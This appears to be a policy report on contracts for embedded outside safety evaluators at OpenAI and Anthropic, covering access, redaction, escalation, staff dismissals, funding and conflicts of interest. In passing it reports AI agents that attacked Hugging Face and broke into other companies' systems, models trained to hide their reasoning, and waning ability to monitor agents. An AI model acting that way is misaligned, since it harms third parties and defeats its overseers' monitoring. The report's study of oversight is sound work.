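Developers reasonably want to know who will be working in their offices, but a company could use its veto over the evaluator's staff to keep out the people most likely to find problems. If it can reject anyone without explanation, the evaluator will learn to propose people who won't cause trouble. The contract should therefore list the grounds for rejecting someone, require a written reason for each rejection, and let the evaluator publish how many people the company rejected.

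In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, though "conflicts of interest" could be read to cover a researcher who has criticised OpenAI in public.

The companies have also considered restricting what embedded evaluators can do. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a ban would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations. Even then, it would make evaluations harder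 to staff, because so few people are qualified. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced its November agreements, includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

### Asking for more access

No evaluator knows at the start everything they will need. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The right to publish refusals matters a lot because a company that turns down a sensible request knows that people will read about it.

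The contract would be stronger with a deadline. If OpenAI takes two weeks to answer a request, a third of Transluce's pilot has gone.

Apollo's terms are more detailed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Even within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

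That promise is useful but hard to enforce. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method that taught a model to hide its reasoning would be both a trade secret and an embarrassment. OpenAI could withhold the details as a trade secret, and Apollo could not prove that avoiding embarrassment was part of the reason.

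### Talking to employees

Staff can tell evaluators where to look, so the best contracts let evaluators contact anyone who works on the subject of the evaluation and let staff contact evaluators in private. Under the worst contracts, the company chooses the few people evaluators can interview and has a manager sit in.

Apollo's arrangement lies between the two, closer to the restrictive end. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo must also route any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

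Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Attestation is useful because it lets the company check what its staff tell the evaluator and put the correct version on record. An engineer might, for example, say wrongly over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend. Attestation also protects the engineer from having to stand behind a casual remark. But the clause only works if the company has to reply by a certain date and the evaluator can report a refusal. Otherwise the company could suppress a true statement by never answering. Apollo has secured the right to report refusals, which is the more important of the two conditions.

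These clauses restrict evaluators more in combination than they appear to individually. Suppose Apollo had been at OpenAI under its present terms in late May 2026, and someone on the team that first noticed the agents' misconduct had wanted to warn it. Unless OpenAI had approved that person as a contact, Apollo would have had to tell OpenAI before hearing the details, so the employee would have known from the start that the company would learn who had talked. Apollo would then have needed either an attestation or its own proof before publishing anything, and OpenAI could have withheld the relevant logs on security grounds. Apollo might still have made the matter public, since it could have reported the refusals.

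### Redaction and editorial control

A redaction right lets the developer remove confidential material from a report before publication. Almost everyone accepts that some such right is necessary, because a full description of a weakness in the developer's defences would help attackers. People disagree about how much the developer should be allowed to remove and whether readers should be told that something was removed.

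OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the phrase could cover most of the evidence in a report. But Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the freedom to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

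Apollo is right to insist on this clause. It doesn't require the company to reveal any secrets, and it prevents the worst outcome, a heavily cut report that looks complete. Readers still can't check a conclusion if OpenAI has removed the evidence for it. METR's report on four companies had the same limitation.

Transluce accepted a more damaging restriction, which bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one such model. If Transluce had tested that model in June and found that it would break into other companies' systems, Transluce could have told OpenAI and its board but not the public. Of all the published terms, this one conflicts most directly with the purpose of having embedded evaluators.

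Editorial control is the power to decide what the rest of the report says. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

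Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose this under their summer agreement, so OpenAI's usual practice evidently had at least one exception. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

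A broad right to redact also weakens editorial independence. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with that power can remove facts from a report even if the evaluator controls the wording. Anyone reading a new agreement should therefore check how it defines "confidential" before checking who controls the text.

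Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo plans two reports from its four months of work, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's subversive reasoning. Two reports in four months is about the right pace. Delaying publication is reasonable when a company needs to fix a weakness, provided that the contract limits the delay.

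### Escalation

An evaluator and a company will eventually disagree about a redaction or a refused request. Transluce first takes a dispute to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

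This clause is fairly good because it takes a disputed finding beyond the people whose work is under review to a board committee, which can't later claim that nobody told it. A report that must reach the committee is also less likely to get lost the way the warning signs from May did.

Every step in Transluce's route for disputes ends inside OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. The published terms provide no outside arbitrator, no government office to which Transluce can take a dispute, and no time limit for a reply. Slow replies would do little harm in an argument about wording, but they could do a great deal if an evaluator believed that a training run should stop that week. For such cases, a contract should give the evaluator a named person to call, an answer within a day or two, and permission to go to a government institute if nobody acts. A weak contract names only the evaluator's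 everyday contact, who may have no power to stop a training run.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four evaluators, and they differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them | Relevant code, training data, checkpoints, monitoring systems, approved staff | OpenAI can withhold information and redact evidence |
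| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR | Two assessments planned, the second not yet settled | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | A single training run |
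| Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the most freedom within its limits. It sets its own priorities for the chosen run, decides which experiments to try, and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called it extremely narrow. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, which the first phase doesn't include.

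Goodfire's researchers will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network, to help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but ITPro notes that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is useful engineering, but thezvi fairly compares it to contract work, and OpenAI shouldn't count it as independent assessment.

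Having four evaluators gives limited protection against one evaluator's mistakes, because they mostly study different things. If Transluce misjudges OpenAI's alignment tests, nobody else has the job of reviewing those tests. Apollo and METR overlap a little, since both will look at what models do during training.

None of the four is mainly about the limits on internal agents, although those limits failed in July and Charnock and colleagues count them among the minimum areas to examine. METR's second assessment would cover monitoring, another of those areas, if the two sides can agree on its scope.

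The agreements also leave out the first task on Amodei's list for embedded evaluators, checking whether a company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come close to doing this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks. Transluce would then have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

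### What Anthropic has in place

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the arrangement in October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. The terms are much clearer for METR, the second evaluator, whose six-person team was announced the same month. That team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk teams, with a short list of exceptions.

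Anthropic told Reuters that, in current talks with evaluators it has worked with before, it had made clear that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship.

The second policy is hard to reconcile with a promise of publication without editorial control. A new firm probably needs more help to avoid technical errors, but Anthropic could give that help through comments, without also requiring approval. The rule also gives the weakest terms to the evaluators with the least bargaining power. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, the first embedded evaluator it named could be working under worse terms than the second.

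METR has already shown that it can publish findings that are awkward for Anthropic. On 5 November it released an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build its successors on its own, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. One report doesn't prove that METR could publish anything it liked, but it's better evidence of METR's freedom to publish than a clause in a contract.

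Anthropic's arrangement is still small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, and a team that also has to design its own tests will leave much of it unread. Krell's firm sells security services, so it has some interest in the view that more testing is necessary. His point about team size is still sound, and it applies equally to Apollo's six people at OpenAI.

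METR's terms at Anthropic are better on access, staff contact and publication than any that OpenAI has announced. OpenAI works with more organisations and has published more of the individual conditions, partly because Transluce and Apollo insisted on describing them. A full comparison won't be possible until Faculty's terms are known.

### Is it employee-like access?

Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the November agreements drew complaints within a day. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Those who could were limited to approved staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, so their access fell short of an employee's.

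Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But the article also quotes METR's own description, from October, of good access as access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

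OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing current safety claims.

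The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research argued on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and seven weeks later it announced a pilot with much less, as a first step toward broader rights. The lack of an industry standard doesn't help OpenAI much, because Altman's promise contained its own standard, which OpenAI's staff could have applied by comparing the evaluators' permissions with those of one of its own alignment researchers.

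Some of the critics' points are stronger than others. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading the company's Slack, and staff might write less freely if they knew outsiders were reading. Slack matters more to an evaluator looking for unreported problems, since a worried engineer will often mention something to colleagues long before anyone writes a formal report. For the same reason, the list of approved contacts is the more serious restriction. The narrow scopes are acceptable in a pilot but would be much harder to defend in a permanent arrangement.

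OpenAI can fairly answer that narrow assessments are better than none, and that it agreed to them voluntarily. It presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and they probably satisfy that looser pledge. But as thezvi points out, OpenAI made that connection without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, which looks like a retreat from it. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be a good test of whether the pilot was a first step, as OpenAI says. It will have been one if the team gets a wider choice of contacts and can publish results on internal models.

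### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees to feel safe talking to them, and dismissals at OpenAI may have made that harder. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a statement printed in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

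A week later, the three publicly gave their own account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given the reason for the firing only verbally and without details, as "the way I communicated with METR". "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

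Balesni reported being told on the exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much talk with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and OpenAI staff.

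OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They said they would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

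The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and it usually keeps individual employment matters private. The three former employees have described what OpenAI told them but can't show what its investigation found. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but one that wanted to get rid of critics could give the same reason.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It has not done so outright, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR, though they would probably say the agreement is too narrow. Balesni recalled outside auditors haggling with OpenAI that same week over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's promise. None of them had a good answer. After OpenAI published the November terms, all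 three said the structure made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to.

The effect on staff doesn't depend much on which side is right about the dismissals. An employee who gets a question from Apollo knows that METR's main contact at the company lost his job, and that he says it was because of how he talked to METR. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the contact did wrong, so the employee's safest reply is a cautious one, or a suggestion that Apollo ask someone else. Nobody has measured how many people at OpenAI now think this way, though the three former employees say their colleagues are afraid.

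OpenAI's rules on contact probably add to the problem, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't speak to Apollo about anything important without the company finding out. Anthropic's staff at least know what the company expects of them, because it encouraged them to speak openly with METR's team.

A contract could better protect employees by stating which subjects they may discuss with evaluators and promising that the company won't punish them for honest answers within those limits. It could also require the board's safety committee to review the case before the company dismisses anyone over contact with an evaluator. These terms would protect someone in Korbak's position who had done only what the job required, but not someone who gave a competitor the plans for the next model. They would help OpenAI show that it had good reasons for a dismissal.

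## Paying evaluators and handling conflicts of interest

An evaluator with a contractual right to publish a damaging finding may still hesitate because it could lose a paying client. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has acknowledged that it has reasons to stay on good terms with them.

### Dependence without fees

In its account of its funding, METR says AI companies give it "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that this free use of the companies' models, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep relations with the companies cordial.

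The free computing credits OpenAI provided for the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack were worth about $400,000. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that security tests now use so much computing that building good ones is becoming too expensive for outsiders. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. A company that refuses nothing can therefore still weaken an evaluation by leaving the limit low.

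Early access matters even more, because an evaluator that can't see the newest models can tell the public little about them. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. METR has described how its need for good relations with companies affected its report on four of them. Each company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

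METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing. Letting companies withdraw silently was a bigger concession, because if one had withdrawn after reading an unfavourable private report, the public would not have known that it had taken part.

The prospect of more work has a similar effect. METR and Transluce will both write up their first results at OpenAI while the company decides what follow-up work to offer them.

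Anthropic can also reward evaluators with more access and more freedom to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company is creating three levels of outside assessment. Groups at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only group at the highest level. A group that wants to move up has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if nobody ever mentions it.

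Individual evaluators may also want to work for the companies one day, and their employer's policy on fees does not address that conflict of interest. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a stream of outside experts joining AI developers. One of them, Dean Ball, contributed to the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal and joined OpenAI in June 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

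Many evaluators also have former colleagues at the companies. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). People learn to judge frontier models mainly by working on them, so a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best evaluators. Friendships also help evaluators find out what is happening at the companies. The practical remedy is for evaluators to disclose close ties and not evaluate the work of their friends and partners.

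### Where the main evaluators get their money

METR is funded by donations. Its first large grant came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). RAND (2024) lists the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the group's members. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

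METR names many of its other supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It won't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule is stricter than its earlier one. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

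The current rule doesn't cover a donor who only owns shares in an AI company. In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on philanthropy tied to the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. According to Bass, the shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that it hadn't received the shares, and Moskovitz said that a foundation held all of them and that he didn't benefit personally.

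Even if Bass is right about the money, the link to METR's findings is weak, because a donor's foundation gains very little from one favourable review. METR's public list of funders can't confirm or refute Bass's claim, because it names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and size, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR could answer most such allegations by publishing a similar list.

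Apollo Research generally asks its clients for fair market payment because it wants evaluation to develop as other professional services have, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules are sensible, but a client can still hire a different evaluator next time.

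Goodfire has investors to satisfy. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), though the headline gives a different figure. The investors include venture capital firms and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic had invested $1 million in 2025.

OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught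 Sam Altman’s Eye*.

OpenAI and Goodfire never agreed on a sale. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the first report, says Goodfire's managers expected the company to be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. In November, Goodfire became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

Goodfire therefore has a small investor that competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI is a client that recently wanted to buy Goodfire for over four times its February valuation. Goodfire also plans to sell tools to both companies. These ties don't make its research wrong, but if Goodfire ever issued a public verdict on OpenAI's safety, readers would need to know whether the two were still discussing a purchase. Readers of Accenture's evaluations of Anthropic, conducted through Faculty, would likewise need to know that Accenture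 promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

Government testers have much less money than the companies they test. The American institute gets $10 million a year, a seventh of the commitments METR raised in six months, though METR may spend that over several years. The British institute reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that a draft bill in Congress would have raised the American budget to $100 million.

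### Who could pay

When the developer pays, the evaluator can grow with demand, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. But the company also chooses its evaluator and can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits may become rubber stamps when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They recommend standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel early would also help, because the evaluator could publish unfavourable findings without losing the remaining years of work.

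When philanthropy funds evaluators, their income doesn't depend on what they find. It has paid for much of METR's work, and it also pays for some work that governments need. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money from entrepreneurs, describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI for tests of manipulation that the European AI Office can use. But donors choose subjects that interest them and may lose interest. It's also odd for charities to cover the safety costs of some of the richest companies.

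With a pooled fund, developers pay a levy and somebody else picks the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion. They estimate that a year of auditing at the third of their four assurance levels would cost several million dollars per company. At $5 million each, auditing all six signatories of the White House accord would cost $30 million a year, less than half of METR's recent commitments. Deciding who runs the pool is harder than funding it. If the planned standards body SAFA ran it and the developers controlled SAFA, they would still be jointly choosing their own evaluators.

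The state can pay evaluators itself and give them legal powers that a donor can't, but it can also neglect them. The head of the American institute resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, and the institute still had no permanent leader in November. Public money protects an evaluator from pressure by the companies, but leaves it open to pressure from ministers who want good news about an industry they support.

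Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay evaluators, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This would work best for ordinary accidents, because an insurer that covers at most $1 billion of damage has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion.

They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

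### The Gujarat trial

The state of Gujarat requires industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

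The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same firms reported more honestly under the new system than under the old, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

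The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The drop in pollution matters more than the improvement in reporting, because the purpose of honest reports is to get polluters to clean up.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from random assignment or the repeated measurements, because the main changes were introduced together.

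### What would carry over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI, because a pool can pay six AI evaluators as easily as it paid Gujarat's auditors. But it would reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate by less than it did in Gujarat, because AI developers also supply access and computing power. A Gujarat auditor needed little from the plant beyond permission to put a probe in the chimney.

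An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to publish it. Its contract is worth $3 million over the next three years, and the developer's free computing and early access are worth another $500,000. Publishing makes the evaluator 40 percentage points more likely to lose anything the developer controls, but only 2 points more likely to lose a contract with a pool, which takes less notice of the developer's complaints. In the last row, the pool has another team repeat one evaluation in five and drops any evaluator that hid a fault.

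| Who pays | Expected loss from publishing | Expected loss from staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.2 million in fees + $200,000 in access = $1.4 million | None |
| Philanthropy | $200,000 in access | None |
| Pool without repeat checks | $60,000 in fees + $200,000 in access = $260,000 | None |
| Pool with repeat checks | $260,000 | 20% of $3 million = $600,000 |

Changing who pays the evaluator cuts the cost of publishing a fault by more than 80%, but staying silent is still cheaper until somebody checks the evaluator's work. In the last row, the second team needs to find the hidden fault only a little under half the time for publishing to remain the cheaper choice. The pool could reduce the remaining $200,000 cost by buying computing at the ordinary price, but it couldn't buy early access in the same way, so developers would have to promise that as a condition of joining.

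The example leaves out the evaluator's conscience and reputation, and both matter. METR would lose much of its support if donors learned that it had buried a serious finding. But a system for the whole industry should also work for evaluators that care less about their reputation than METR does.

For some AI evaluations, a second team can check the results by running the same test on the same saved version of a model, or by rereading a random sample of transcripts. It's much harder to repeat a judgement about whether a company's monitoring is adequate. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be a mistake for now. In Gujarat, the technicians' reading was a good measure of the truth, but two teams assessing a model's alignment could agree and both be wrong. A bonus for agreement would encourage evaluators to copy one another.

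Random assignment is the hardest part to copy from Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough interchangeable auditors to assign at random. Frontier AI has a handful of companies to evaluate and perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and an expert in biology can't replace an expert in deceptive models. A random draw among the two or three groups qualified for a given task would still stop the company from choosing the friendliest, but the chosen group would know that it would need the same company's cooperation again within a year or two.

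The AI industry also has no regulator like Gujarat's. Plant operators there knew that honest reports went to an authority that could shut their plants down. An AI developer that receives an honest and damning report from a voluntary pool can ignore it or leave the pool.

In a reasonable first version, the companies that signed the accord would pay a fixed annual sum in advance. A board without a developer majority would appoint each company's lead evaluator for two or three years, and a second team would repeat part of the work. This would keep most of what worked in Gujarat without requiring dozens of evaluators.

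### Two warnings from finance

Having more evaluators would prevent any company from pressuring the only qualified group, but experience with credit rating agencies suggests this might not solve the problem. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. For years Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

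The likely reason is that a borrower with three rating agencies to choose from can more easily leave a strict one. The same could happen in AI if new evaluators appear while developers still choose who evaluates them. More evaluators are desirable for other reasons, since a ChinaTalk podcast has already discussed METR's "monopoly on trust". But the rules on who chooses evaluators should come before the new evaluators, or at least at the same time.

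After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the work of audit firms. The board gets its money from fees on companies and brokers rather than from the firms it inspects, so it combines a levy with something like Gujarat's repeat visits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

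KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, had been doing badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and it hired people from the board. Some of them brought or obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used the lists to improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2019. The board's sound funding didn't protect its inspections from staff who moved to the firm they inspected.

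### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it evaluates. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. An evaluator's employee who may soon join a developer has a reason to please it, and someone who has just left a developer may go easy on old friends or on decisions they helped make.

The wait is a serious drawback when skilled people are scarce. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite all the money it had raised, Business Standard reports. If the field had 300 specialists, and 30 of them moved between AI companies and evaluators each year, a one-year wait would keep a tenth of the field idle at any time. The rule would also deter some good candidates from becoming evaluators.

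A narrower rule for people who join an evaluator from a developer would bring most of the benefit with far fewer drawbacks. They could start work at once but would stay off evaluations of their former employer for a year or two. Even with only a handful of frontier developers, they would still have plenty to do. They would also have to sell any shares in their former employer or stay off its evaluations for as long as they held them, because a waiting period doesn't remove their financial interest. They would still know their former employer's secrets when they evaluated its competitors, so their duty of confidentiality would have to continue.

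People who leave an evaluator for an AI company need a stricter rule, because they may already have softened a report before they leave. A wait of six months to a year before joining a company they have personally evaluated seems reasonable, and the pool or the evaluator should pay them for it. Otherwise only people with savings could afford to take the job. At a hypothetical salary of $300,000, paying ten people a year for six months each would cost $1.5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the evaluations. Losing their time would matter more, but they could spend some of the wait training new evaluators or checking colleagues' work on other companies.

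Evaluators should also have to tell their employer as soon as they discuss a job with a company they are evaluating, and hand the evaluation to someone else the same day. This rule costs almost nothing and covers the months before a move, when the temptation to please a future employer is strongest.

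## Preventing one company's goals from shaping the evaluation

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still run a test that favours one of them. If Anthropic's staff wrote most of the questions, or an OpenAI model marked the answers, the results could be biased towards that company even if everyone involved was honest. This bias does more harm in a shared evaluation than in a private one, because it affects every company's result.

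### Ways to dominate a shared evaluation

A company can shape an evaluation most directly by writing the tests. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI tested mainly for faults they already knew from their own models. If customers and officials were going to compare companies by the results, the company that wrote the tests would instead have a reason to leave out subjects its models do badly on. It could also benefit unintentionally, since the people who write its tests and the people who train its models probably agree about what a good answer looks like.

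Someone also has to set the pass marks and decide how much each test counts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on many aspects of safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and xAI, and ranked Mistral last. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can run the models on their own machines and add their own safety controls. It complained that the index penalises this approach, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

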